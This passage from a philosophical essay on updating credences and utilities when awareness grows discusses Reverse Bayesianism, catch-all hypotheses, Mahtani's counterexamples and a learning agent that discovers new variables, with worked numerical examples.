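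The ratios between the old *states* haven't changed, so Karni and Vierø's theorem still holds in this version of the case. But the ratio between two old *propositions* has changed, because one of them is also true in the new state. Steele and Stefánsson formulate Reverse Bayesianism for propositions of this kind, and allow that it may be defensible within its supporters' narrower models. Anyone who applies the rule to ordinary sentences such as "they are warm friends" needs to check whether those sentences are also true in any of the new states.

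A weaker principle, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity, fits these numbers. It requires only that your new credences, conditional on the old possibilities, match your old credences. If you supposed that there was no party, you would again give 0.8 to an affair. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent can violate even this principle in an expansion. They reject it for refinements, where it implies Reverse Bayesianism.

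Karni and Vierø treat the speed of light differently. In their version, light from a moving torch reaches its target at the usual speed, without the torch's speed added. Both the act and the consequence were familiar, but Newtonian physicists thought the combination impossible, so the discovery is a new link between them. The 2020 generalization uses the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no sign of the Earth's motion through the aether, to illustrate a new consequence that rules out old states. Which description fits depends on what the physicists could already conceive of and whether they gave it any credence.

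A defender of Reverse Bayesianism might reply that "the measured speed of light is constant" expressed a different proposition after Einstein than before, so the two credences were in different propositions. Steele and Stefánsson take the sentence to express the same proposition throughout. They answer that the reply is ad hoc and removes most of the rule's interest.

Taken literally, the defence means that the old hypothesis has no exact counterpart in the new model, which makes the case a reconceptualization. But then P⁺(A) has no value, so the physicists can neither preserve nor change the ratio. The defender could say instead that the old hypothesis survives as "the speed is constant and special relativity is false". That makes the case an expansion again and preserves the ratio, but only by adding a restriction to the physicists' sentence that they never intended.

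The defence is weak for both examples. In the first, the old hypothesis was about instrument readings, and it still has a counterpart in the new model. The claim that two distant events are simultaneous is a much better candidate for a proposition that changed. In the second, adding the possibility of a birthday party doesn't change anyone's idea of an affair.

Another defence splits each case into an awareness change that preserves the ratios and a later change of belief that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second stage would be an odd kind of learning, with nothing to prompt it. This objection is convincing for the surprise party, which is the better counterexample because the friend offers a suggestion and no further evidence. It is less convincing for special relativity, since the physicists had to accept the theory as well as hear of it, and evidence could have led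 them to accept it.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule holds when the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison between A and B. The commuter can keep her 3 to 1 ratio if a dividing train tells her nothing about delays. If she suspects that trains which divide also tend to run late, she should revise it. (Steele and Stefánsson also have a counterexample for refinement, which raises a separate difficulty.)

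### Dropping the old credences altogether

In these counterexamples, the agent has a specific reason to favour one old proposition over another. She might also lose confidence in her old credences as a whole, because she formed them from a list of possibilities that turned out to be incomplete. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) models this loss of confidence with second-order beliefs, which are credences about which set of credences to use.

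His example is a refinement, though he intends the method for expansions too. An agent considering whether p is true has a credence of 0.9 that the right probability for p is 1/2, and 0.1 that it is 2/3. She acts on the likelier value, 1/2, rather than averaging the two. Then she becomes aware of a second proposition, q, which splits each of her two states.

Reverse Bayesianism allows many ways of extending each set of credences to the four new states. Suppose she considers ten ways of extending the first set and gives each a tenth of its 0.9, which is 0.09. She considers only one way of extending the second set, which gets the full 0.1. This is the most likely option, so she adopts it, and her working probability for p rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An observer would see her violate Reverse Bayesianism, even though she followed it at the second level and every option she considered extends one of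 her old sets of credences.

The jump depends on using only the most likely set of credences. If she averaged over all the sets, her probability for p would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after. The jump also depends on how many extensions she considers for each set, which seems a poor reason to change one's mind about p. Schipper acknowledges that his procedure is somewhat non-Bayesian.

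Still, the model describes an agent who abandons her old credences because of a new idea, without any new data, which Reverse Bayesianism rules out. Schipper thinks such a change may fit what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. He doesn't reject Reverse Bayesianism, and expects it to become more important in economics, where it makes results comparable across levels of awareness.

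### Do people follow the rule?

*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports no systematic departure from Reverse Bayesianism in laboratory experiments where the new situation kept elements of the old one. Becker and colleagues had presented two of the experiments, both preregistered, in 2023.

In the first experiment, 344 students from Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 and 36 balls worth 190. They estimated the share of each kind, under a payment scheme designed to reward honest estimates. The experimenters then emptied 15 balls from a hidden urn into the first one and asked again. The new balls were all worth 15 for some participants and all worth 375 for others. The experimenters had told only some participants beforehand that new balls might appear.

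The average estimates for the two old prizes fell by 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points, as they should when new balls are added. The ratio between the two estimates did not change significantly in three of the four groups. In the fourth, which had received the warning and saw the high prize, the ratio moved one way for 61 of 100 participants and the other way for 29.

"No systematic departure" is a claim about groups. Only about a fifth of the participants kept their ratio exactly constant, and in most groups similar numbers of the others raised and lowered it. The task also favours the rule, because adding 15 new balls cannot change how many of the old ones are worth 80 or 190. Constant ratios are therefore the right answer, and Steele and Stefánsson would expect them too, since the new balls are irrelevant to the old comparison. An experiment closer to the surprise party would test the disputed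 cases.

Becker and colleagues also looked at how much credence people reserve for what they haven't seen. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 participants gave estimates for the two known prizes that added up to 1, which left nothing for a third.

In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew 30 times from each of four virtual urns and gave an explicit estimate for unseen colours after every draw. These estimates shrank as the draws went on. When a third or fourth colour appeared, the ratios between the known colours again did not shift significantly after correction for the number of tests. But the students gave the new colour and the remaining unseen ones together more credence than they had given the unseen colours just before. Becker and colleagues connect this with a known bias, the tendency to give a possibility more credence when its parts are described separately.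 Some increase is reasonable, though, since De Morgan's rule raises the same total from 1/10 to 2/11 in the example with the green ball.

The 2025 paper also covers cases where the whole regime may change. In these cases, participants eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted a completely different one. This is closer to the behavior of Schipper's agent than to that of Karni and Vierø's.

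## When possibilities are split

The default after a refinement is that old propositions keep their credences and each new state inherits the utility of the old state it came from. If f is the map from new states to old ones, then

P⁺(f⁻¹(A)) = P(A) for every old proposition A, and

U⁺(s) = U(f(s)) for every new state s.

The default doesn't determine how an old state's credence divides among its successors, or whether the new distinction should matter to the agent's goal.

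### What the default leaves open

In *Unforeseen Evidence*, a patient starts with credences of 1/2 in disease A, 1/4 in B and 1/4 in C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2. By default, these share C's 1/4 in any proportion. The doctor also tells him that his tests rule out C2. He can conditionalize on this, but the result depends on how he divided the 1/4 between C1 and C2.

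| Share of C's credence given to C1 | A | B | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.645 | 0.323 | 0.032 |
| 1/2 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 9/10 | 0.513 | 0.256 | 0.231 |

In every row he still thinks A twice as likely as B, because the news doesn't favour either over the other. But his credence in C1 ranges from 3% to 23% across the rows, and his old beliefs give him no reason to prefer any row. To choose between them, he needs further information, such as how common each variant is.

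The division can also matter before the agent learns anything more, if she cares about the new distinction. Suppose the cinema-goer values a thriller at 6, a comedy at 2 and an evening at home at 3. With a credence of 0.5 in each genre, going out is worth 4. She then becomes aware that the film's language level could be high or low. If each new state keeps the utility of the state it was split from, going out is still worth 4, however she divides her credence between high and low. But suppose she realizes that a high-level film is worth 0 to her because she couldn't follow it. If level is independent of genre and p is her credence that the level is low, going out is worth 4p, so she should stay at home unless p is above 0.75.

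*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends rational choice theory to discoveries of this sort, and treats refinements of belief and of value in one formalism. It shows that when several agents refine their values, zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, characteristically become positive-sum. For example, two people fighting over an orange may find, once they distinguish the peel from the flesh, that one of them wants only the peel.

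An AI system's goal comes from somebody else, so it can't decide whether a new distinction matters by consulting its own tastes. Builders who assigned a utility to thrillers may have had no view about language level, or may have assumed the film would be easy to follow. The same problem arises for a system built to make diamonds that discovers that carbon has several isotopes. If the new possibilities inherit the old utilities, the system is assuming that the distinction is irrelevant. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the system can't confirm it from the two models alone.

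### Bradley's argument for rigidity

The philosopher Richard Bradley defends the credence half of the default in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). His argument builds on rigidity, a property of conditionalization. As Steele and Stefánsson explain, an agent who conditionalizes on E becomes certain of E and, by rigidity, keeps her credences conditional on E unchanged. Rigidity makes learning conservative, since the agent changes only what the evidence directly affects.

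Bradley extends rigidity to awareness growth, which yields the condition introduced earlier as Awareness Rigidity. If D is the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true, then

P⁺(A | D) = P(A).

After a refinement, D has credence 1, so the equation reduces to P⁺(A) = P(A), the result that Karni and Vierø also reach.

The argument assumes that merely thinking of a distinction gives the agent no reason to revise her beliefs about the old propositions. Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction will rescue Bradley's general principle. Bradley (2022) responds to critics of his book in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, including on the topic of growing awareness.

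### Why a thriller becomes likelier

Steele and Stefánsson's counterexample continues the cinema story. When the agent thinks of language level, it occurs to her that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so she becomes much more confident that the level is low than high. Because she also associates simple language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller, although she has only thought of a new way films differ.

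With invented numbers, suppose she gave 0.5 to each genre. She now gives 0.8 to a low level, and thinks the chance of a thriller is 0.7 if the level is low and 0.2 if it is high. Her credence in a thriller is then

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

To keep it at 0.5 without changing the 0.7 and 0.2, she would have to give a low level a credence of exactly 0.6, whatever she thinks of the owner. If hard films are worth 0 to her and the other utilities are as before, going out is worth 2.88 when her credence in a low level is 0.6, and 3.84 when it is 0.8. Staying at home is worth 3, so she would stay at home in the first case and go out in the second.

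A defender of the default can reply that the person in the example had been reasoning carelessly. She already knew about the owner, so she should have expected a simple film, and hence a thriller, from the start. On this view, she is correcting an old mistake, and we learn nothing about awareness growth from her case.

Steele and Stefánsson agree that the owner's character was always a reason to expect a simple film. But she hadn't considered that a film's language could make it simple or difficult. Without that distinction, she could not have inferred the genre from the owner's character in this way.

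Their answer works for the agent they describe. The reply would work only if she could have connected simple-minded owners with thrillers directly, and nothing in the story suggests she could. An ideal reasoner might have thought of language level earlier, but then she would already have been aware of it.

The defender can also divide the change into two stages, as in the expansion cases. In the first stage, the agent assigns 0.6 to a low level and keeps "thriller" at 0.5. In the second, she raises her credence in a low level to 0.8, which raises "thriller" to 0.6. The arithmetic works, but she never had any reason to assign 0.6 to a low level. We obtained that number by working backwards from the credence that the default was supposed to protect.

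The example works only if something the agent already knew bears on the new distinction and that distinction bears on an old proposition. If she knew nothing relevant about language level, she could choose a credence about it without changing her view of the genre. If level had nothing to do with genre, her opinion of the owner wouldn't affect her credence in a thriller. Someone comparing two models can check for both connections before applying the default.

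### Can any norm fix the new credences?

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, considers someone who classifies people's politics as left or right. Her credence is 4/5 that her friend Jan is on the left and 1/5 that Jan is on the right. She then learns that people can also be libertarian or authoritarian, so her two states become four. Pettigrew leaves the four new credences as question marks. By default, her credences in the two left-wing states must add up to 4/5, but they could be 2/5 each, or 7/10 and 1/10.

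Pettigrew doubts that even the totals have to stay fixed. In another version, someone with no relevant information assigns credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably assign credence 1/4 to each of the four positions, as she would have if she had known about all four from the start. Her credence that Jan is a liberal then rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

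To see whether anything rules this out, Pettigrew applies six arguments for conditionalization to awareness growth. The arguments support norms of very different strength.

The strictest norm comes from an argument by Dmitri Gallow about the accuracy of credences. Suppose we measure inaccuracy as the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Someone whose credence in "liberal" is 1/3 expects a credence of x to have an inaccuracy of

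(1/3)(1 − x)² + (2/3)x².

This is lowest at x = 1/3, at about 0.22, compared with 0.25 at x = 1/2. So, judged by her old credences, she does best to keep them. Pettigrew calls this norm Conservatism, and it is the default for refinements.

A betting argument supports a much weaker norm: her old credence must be a weighted average of the credences she might move to. Suppose her credence that Jan is on the left is 1/2. She plans to lower it to 5/12 if she comes to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if she comes to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. These two credences average 1/2, so her plan satisfies the norm, although she has no reason for either change. According to another argument, she should adopt the plan for changing her credences that has the highest expected utility. She cannot calculate this, because her old states don't specify what she will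 become aware of, so the argument imposes no constraint.

Pettigrew concludes that Gallow's argument applies only while an agent still trusts her old credences. If she realizes that she set them using an incomplete list of possibilities, she may stop trusting them, and he thinks no norm determines when she should. Usually she loses trust only in the related credences. Hearing about ordoliberals may make her doubt her credences about Jan's politics, but not her estimate of how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

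Moving from 1/3 to 1/2 without evidence has a drawback. Whatever Jan's politics are, she would have had a lower total inaccuracy if she had held 5/12 both before and after. Pettigrew accepts that changes of this kind have this drawback. But by the time she reconsiders, she can't change what she used to believe, and staying at 1/3 isn't guaranteed to be better than moving to 1/2.

I find it more worrying that equal division makes her beliefs depend on her vocabulary. If she learned of ten kinds of liberal, she would have 12 positions and a credence of 10/12 that Jan is a liberal. Pettigrew points out that the usual hierarchy of political categories deserves no special weight, since getting a position recognized at the top level can be a clever political move. This is a good reason to distrust the original three categories, but it doesn't justify trusting a longer list.

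Starting again is also less disruptive when the agent has evidence. Suppose her 4/5 credence that Jan is on the left came from a starting credence of 1/2 and evidence that was four times as likely if Jan is on the left. If she starts again with 1/4 in each of the four states, and the evidence bears only on left and right, she ends up with 2/5 in each left-wing state and 1/10 in each right-wing one, so her total for the left is still 4/5. The default holds here because the new distinction splits both old states into the same number of parts.

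### How people respond to a longer description

The bias that Becker and colleagues invoked for their urn results is the subject of support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. In this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

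s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting a description into parts, called unpacking, usually increases its total support. In one study, participants estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. One group gave "natural causes" an average of 58%. Others gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, a total of 73%.

Participants might have taken the mention of a specific cause as a hint that it was common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit obviously carried no information, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

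Researchers recently carried out a registered replication of a related 2003 study by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. The *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter* reports that, unexpectedly, participants could give answers that implied a total probability other than 100%. The team departed from its registered analysis and reconstructed the probabilities from one of the answers. Such details matter because the effects studied in this field involve probabilities that don't sum correctly.

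The people in the 1994 study had heard of cancer, so they were unaware of it only in the loose sense in which Steele and Stefánsson count absent-mindedness as unawareness. They also had nothing like the cinema-goer's opinion of the owner to justify the higher total. The finding therefore doesn't show that the default is wrong. But it means that when a person's credence in an old proposition rises after a split, the longer description alone may explain the rise.

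### A learning agent that discovers new variables

Engineers have long used versions of the default. Chang and Fung, whose paper on Bayesian networks dates from 1990 although it went online in 2013, required that splitting one variable's states leave credences about the other variables unchanged. In their example, an analyst splits "vehicle" into "tank" and "truck" in a ratio of one to four. If a vehicle on good terrain used to produce a certain sensor reading with probability 0.45, the new probabilities must satisfy

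0.2 × P(reading | tank) + 0.8 × P(reading | truck) = 0.45.

For example, the analyst can choose 0.85 for tanks and 0.35 for trucks. But if the proportion of tanks depends on which military unit is present, Chang and Fung's method requires the analyst to keep the old value of 0.45 for both.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that makes such changes while it learns to act. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential decisions, with states, actions and rewards. In a factored one, each state is a list of values for variables such as "raining" and "robot has coffee", so discovering a new variable splits the old states.

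The agent learns from experience and from an expert who knows the whole problem. It can expand its awareness in three ways:

- If it performs badly enough, the expert names a better action, which may be new to it.
- If two pieces of advice conflict, recommending different actions in what looks to the agent like the same state, it asks which variable differed.
- If no reward function over the variables it considers relevant fits the rewards it has received, it asks for another variable that affects reward.

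Suppose a robot has learned from experience what makes it wet when it moves. It gives 0.7 to the hypothesis that only rain matters and 0.3 to the hypothesis that none of its variables do. It then discovers the variable "has umbrella". Innes and Lascarides split each old hypothesis into a version without the new variable and a version with it, which receive shares of 1 − ρ and ρ. With their setting of ρ = 0.1, the new prior is:

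| What affects getting wet | Old posterior | New prior |
|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Rain and umbrella | none | 0.07 |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Umbrella only | none | 0.03 |

"Rain matters" keeps its credence of 0.7, as the default requires. The parameter ρ determines what the default leaves open, and its low value reflects a preference for simple explanations.

The agent also has to estimate how strong each influence is. It did not previously record whether it had an umbrella, so its old counts are incomplete. Using all the data for the old hypotheses and only recent data for the new ones would bias the comparison, because learners tend to favour a model scored on less data. Innes and Lascarides therefore discard the counts and turn the probabilities learned from them into a modest number of imaginary observations. A parameter K, set to 5, controls the weight of these observations.

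When the agent discovers a variable, it keeps its estimates of the future reward from each state. It assumes that the variable makes no difference until experience shows otherwise. This applies the utility half of the default to estimated values. If the expert says that the variable affects reward, the agent also reconsiders its reward function.

Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on two standard problems. In Coffee Robot, a robot fetches coffee for its owner and should preferably stay dry. The problem has 6 variables, 4 actions and 256 state–action pairs, and at first the robot knows only how to move and whether its owner has coffee. Factory is larger, with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 state–action pairs. The agent starts out believing that the only goal is to connect two components, and has to discover that its reward also depends on matching the quality customers demand.

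Innes and Lascarides mainly compared an agent that kept its earlier learning after each discovery with one that reset its model of the world and its value estimates. An agent that knew the optimal policy and one that acted at random provided upper and lower bounds. They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps on Coffee Robot and 20 runs of 10,000 steps on Factory. On both problems, the agent that kept its earlier learning reached optimal behaviour, and did so faster than the one that reset. They plot cumulative reward but do not state the size of the gap.

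The experiments support keeping old information over discarding it. The comparison agent lost both its credences and its values, so the experiments don't show how much keeping each one helps. They also don't test the default against an agent that revises old credences for a good reason, as the cinema-goer does. The expert's patience also mattered, since a more tolerant expert in Coffee Robot typically never mentioned the umbrella because the agent was already doing well enough without it.

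In *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables* (2024), new states come from a hidden variable that a robot adds to its model after repeatedly bumping into a barrier. The robot then learns to step around the barrier. When it estimates that the hidden variable is probably inactive, it behaves much as it did before.

Zhu and colleagues' agent handles only expansions. It relies on the assumption, which they call the homeland condition, that with high probability no undiscovered state is worth more than the average of the known ones. Innes and Lascarides's agent doesn't need this assumption, but it needs an expert who already knows every variable the agent might be missing.

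## When one change fits two descriptions

The map test compares two lists of states, and whoever writes the lists makes three decisions that can each change the result. They decide whether the old list includes "something else", which old proposition a new state belongs under, and whether a state is a whole theory or an arrangement of things within one.

### Whether the old model contains "something else"

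When the owner of the wrapped book hears of short stories, the change is an expansion because her only states were "novel" and "poems". If her old model also had a third state, "other", for books that are neither, the news would split "other" into "stories" and "something else still". Each new state would then fall within exactly one old state, so the same news would produce a refinement.

De Canson argues that a rational agent's model always has room for such a state. On her *refinement view*, all growth in awareness consists of distinguishing possibilities that the agent had lumped together.

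Her argument starts from what she calls orthodox Bayesianism. Besides following the rules of probability and conditionalization, an orthodox agent has a model in which the union of all states stands for a necessary truth, something that could not have been otherwise. The catch-all then follows in three steps:

1. The agent entertains "novel or poems".
2. An event algebra contains the negation of each of its propositions, so she also entertains "neither a novel nor poems".
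3. "Novel or poems" is not a necessary truth, since the parcel could hold a cookery book. Its negation is therefore a real possibility in her model, and she needs a credence in it.

Necessary truths don't change, so the space of states can't grow either. An orthodox agent can only split what is already there.

On de Canson's derivation, the catch-all belongs to the agent's present state of mind even if she never hears of short stories, because nothing in these steps depends on what she may think of later. Most writers instead treat it as something a modeller adds in advance to make room for future discoveries. The catch-all is also an ordinary kind of proposition. Someone who thinks it may rain also entertains that it may not, and "neither a novel nor poems" has the same logical standing as "no rain".

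### Can the catch-all have a credence?

Critics of the catch-all point out that physicists can compare two theories by how well each fits the evidence, but a theory that nobody has formulated makes no predictions to compare. For this reason, the philosopher Wesley Salmon called the probability of the catch-all utterly intractable.

De Canson answers with cases in which an agent knows a good deal about the catch-all without knowing what it contains. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the owner has good reason to think it is neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who knows that later generations abandoned many successful theories has reason to expect them to abandon today's too. Familiar propositions can also be harder to judge than the catch-all. If the friend has never talked about novels or poems, the owner may have no idea which is more likely. A layperson who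 hears that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are the two candidates for a fundamental theory understands neither any better than "something else".

These cases refute the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasonable credence. They are less help to an agent who must keep updating that credence. To conditionalize on a new observation, she needs to know how probable the observation would be if some unknown theory were true. A general expectation that current theories will fail doesn't give her that probability. De Canson suggests looking more closely at imprecise credences, which use a set of probability functions instead of one.

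Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed in 2016 to keep the catch-all but give it either an indefinite credence or no credence at all. In the second version, as de Canson reports it, every judgement is conditional on one of the explicit hypotheses being true. The owner of the book can say that it is one and a half times as likely to be a novel as to be poems, but not how likely either is.

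Suppose instead that she gives "other" a definite 0.1, leaving 0.54 for "novel" and 0.36 for "poems". The table compares what each model allows when she hears of short stories and follows the default rules.

| Old model | What she keeps | Credence available for "stories" |
|---|---|---|
| No catch-all | The 3 to 2 ratio of "novel" to "poems" | Any value below 1 |
| Catch-all with credence 0.1 | 0.54 for "novel", 0.36 for "poems" | At most 0.1 |
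| Catch-all without a credence | The 3 to 2 ratio | Any value below 1 |

All three models preserve the ratio, but they differ in how much credence the new possibility may receive without a further change of mind. Wenmackers and Romeijn's version has the structure of a refinement, but its credences behave as they would in an expansion.

### Can an agent grasp "all other ways the world might be"?

Steele and Stefánsson find the refinement view more elegant than their own, and they accept that people have credences in very abstract propositions. But they object that the catch-all has to cover everything the agent has left out, so she needs a universal set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she can describe. They doubt that she has access to such a set, or even that the notion is coherent.

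The modeller could include the catch-all only in his own description and treat the agent as implicitly giving it credence 0. Steele and Stefánsson see no need for this when the question is how the agent herself should reason. It would also defeat the purpose of calling the change a refinement, because "stories" would by default take its credence from the catch-all and so start at 0, and conditionalization could never raise it.

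They do allow a *subjective catch-all* for an agent who suspects that she has overlooked something. Their tenant, who is deciding whether to rent or buy, might add "other ways in which the landlord affects my living arrangement". She knows what a landlord is and roughly what would count, even if it hasn't occurred to her that the landlord might sell the flat.

The objection is much stronger against a universal catch-all than against a limited one of this kind. Someone can understand "a book that is neither a novel nor poems" without surveying everything that could exist. But de Canson's derivation needs the universal version, because it takes the whole space of states to represent a necessary truth. Steele and Stefánsson reject that interpretation. De Canson's argument shows what follows from orthodox Bayesianism, but it does not establish whether a given agent or piece of software has a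 catch-all.

She also considers someone who is convinced that all books must be novels or poems, and who therefore has no "other" category to split. De Canson replies that this person has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one. She adds that Bayesians already faced this problem as logical omniscience, the unrealistic demand that agents see every logical relation between propositions. That's a fair defence of orthodoxy, but the person's awareness still grows when she hears of short stories, and someone comparing the person's two models still has to classify the change.

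Similarly, when a program with a fixed list of states is given a new one, the change is a refinement if the program had reserved credence for unlisted cases, and an expansion if it hadn't. Adding "other" to the original list afterwards doesn't turn an expansion into a refinement, because it describes what the modeller now knows.

### The second tenant and the other tails

The verdict can also depend on how one identifies an old state. Mahtani's counterexamples to Reverse Bayesianism turn on this.

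You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing from the shower. You assign probability 0.5 to the landlord singing and 0.5 to Bob singing. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also assign 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant.

"Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal credences, so Reverse Bayesianism requires those credences to stay equal. But if the second tenant is singing, then a tenant is singing and Bob isn't. The two credences can stay equal only if "the second tenant is singing" gets credence 0.

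Restricting the rule to incompatible propositions doesn't help. The credence in the landlord must still equal the credence in "a tenant", and since the two cover every case, both must be 0.5. The credence in the landlord must also equal the credence in Bob, so Bob gets 0.5, which again leaves nothing for the second tenant.

Steele and Stefánsson's restriction to evidentially irrelevant possibilities does better. A new possibility is irrelevant to comparing A with B if both are incompatible with it, or if supposing it true leaves their ratio unchanged. The possibility that the second tenant is singing is irrelevant to comparing the landlord with Bob, since neither is the second tenant, but it is relevant to comparing "the landlord" with "a tenant". The restriction therefore requires you to keep the landlord and Bob equal, but allows you to move to 0.4 for each and 0.2 for the second tenant.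 Your credence that a tenant is singing then rises to 0.6, which is reasonable now that there may be two tenants.

Mahtani describes a second case with the same form. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give heads and tails 0.5 each, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you also give 0.5 to "lion". Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead.

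Heads and lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps their probabilities equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and lion get 0.4 each, and a fair coin now has a 0.6 chance of landing tails, which is absurd. You should keep heads at 0.5 and take Stonehenge's 0.2 from lion.

| | Landlord / heads | Bob / lion | Second tenant / Stonehenge | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | both cases |
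| Keep the first two equal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | the shower |
| Keep the first at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | the coin |

The old credences and the logical relations are the same in both cases, but the right answers differ. No rule that takes only those inputs can get both cases right, so adding further formal restrictions to Reverse Bayesianism won't solve the problem.

The map test has the same ambiguity. The old model of the shower had two states, and the second could be described as either "Bob" or "a tenant". If it is described as "Bob", the second tenant corresponds to no old state, so the change is an expansion. The change is a refinement if the description is "a tenant", since that also covers the second tenant. Checking truth conditions doesn't decide between these readings, because the old model had no state in which one description was true and the other false.

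Which state you should carry over depends on the reason for your old credences. You gave heads 0.5 because the coin has two sides and is fair. The engraving played no part in this, so you should carry over "tails". In the flat, you were comparing people who might be in the shower, and the likelihood of Bob singing relative to the landlord doesn't depend on how many other tenants there are, so you should carry over "Bob". These reasons don't appear in the list of states or in the credences.

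### Attitudes the agent already had, or a choice she has to make?

Mahtani concludes that the missing information lies in attitudes you already had towards the second tenant and Stonehenge, although you had never consciously thought about either. She calls these attitudes dispositional, meaning they show in how you would react.

To support this, she changes the story. You turn on the kitchen tap, which disrupts the shower, and the singer shouts at the landlord that he and Bob are tenants with rights. If this is your first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, you are only mildly surprised. If you have often stayed in this cosy flat with close friends who tell you all their news, you are astonished. You hadn't thought of a second tenant in either version. In her view, only a difference in your earlier attitudes can explain why you are more surprised in one than in the other.

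If those attitudes were credences, your awareness may not have grown in the sense used here. A proposition you could already entertain came to mind, perhaps because something in the singer's voice suggested it, and ordinary conditionalization can handle the rest. Mahtani also allows that the attitudes may not have been credences. She doesn't extend her account to radically new concepts, so it doesn't cover the states of a theory that nobody had yet imagined.

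The argument from surprise is weaker than the two counterexamples. In the cosy flat, you already believed that your friends told you everything important, so the news of a second tenant clashes with that belief. This explains your astonishment using only propositions you were aware of. The counterexamples don't depend on this argument, because they show that something besides the old credences has to settle the new ones, whatever that is.

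Roussos draws a different lesson from them, that Reverse Bayesianism gives bad results when the agent extends her beliefs before she has finished revising her awareness. Awareness revision is the first of his two stages, and it requires her to work out which propositions she now has and which of them are the same as old ones. His formal model makes explicit how an agent distinguishes propositions within one state of awareness and identifies them across two. He then reformulates Reverse Bayesianism to take its input from this model, and the new version can handle cases like Mahtani's.

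The model doesn't determine how the agent should identify the propositions. Roussos proposes that she do so conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of her awareness that the discovery hasn't disturbed. He works this out for a special case and calls the proposal partial. For the coin, conservatism seems to give the right result, since finding out about Stonehenge doesn't disturb the reasoning that a coin has two sides. But applying the proposal requires knowing what the earlier reasoning was. A person can often explain it, but if all we have is a table of probabilities, someone must also have written the reasoning down.

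Utilities raise the same question. Suppose you planned to make coffee for the singer, and gave this a utility of 10 if the singer was Bob and 0 if it was the landlord. Coffee for the second tenant inherits the 10 if you wanted to be kind to tenants, but if you wanted to be kind to Bob, the old utilities don't assign it a value. In the coin case, you can use physical symmetry to decide which proposition to hold fixed. For a goal, you have to find out what its owner cared about, and the owner may never have separated the two aims.

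### A theory as one hypothesis or as many states

Scientific theories create another ambiguity. We can treat each theory as a single hypothesis and ask how likely it is to be true, or we can look at the states of the world it describes. In classical mechanics, these states are arrangements of particles with positions and velocities. A new theory may add one hypothesis to the list and also replace the states.

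Suppose an agent gives classical mechanics a credence of 0.9 and "some other theory" 0.1. It then becomes aware of quantum mechanics and gives it 0.07 of the 0.1, which leaves 0.03 for theories still unknown. Among hypotheses, this is a plain refinement. Next, the agent sees a measurement that has a probability of 0.01 if classical mechanics is true and 0.9 if quantum mechanics is. For the unknown theories it has to guess, and it guesses 0.1. Conditionalizing gives

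0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for classical mechanics,

0.07 × 0.9 = 0.063 for quantum mechanics, and

0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003 for unknown theories.

These add up to 0.075. Dividing each by the total gives new credences of 0.12, 0.84 and 0.04. The catch-all let the agent give the new theory a starting credence, which the agent then updated on the evidence.

Now suppose the agent's goal is to keep a very cold tank at a certain temperature. As in de Blanc's example, its utility function reads the temperature off the movement of atoms in a classical state. To evaluate an action a, the agent has to average over theories T and over the states s within each theory:

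EU(a) = Σ P(T) × Σ P(s | T, a) × U(s), where the first sum runs over theories and the second over states.

The credences P(T) are all in place, but U(s) has no value when s is a quantum state.

The default for refinements gives every quantum state the same utility, u, because they all came from the single old state "some other theory", which had utility u. This value is useless because a tank at the right temperature and a tank that has boiled dry both get it.

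Say the cooling system has two settings. On the low setting, the tank reaches the right temperature with probability 0.3 according to classical mechanics and 0.9 according to quantum mechanics. On the high setting, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. Success in a classical state has a utility of 1 and failure 0. With inherited utilities, the agent calculates

low: 0.12 × 0.3 + 0.88u = 0.036 + 0.88u,

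high: 0.12 × 0.6 + 0.88u = 0.072 + 0.88u.

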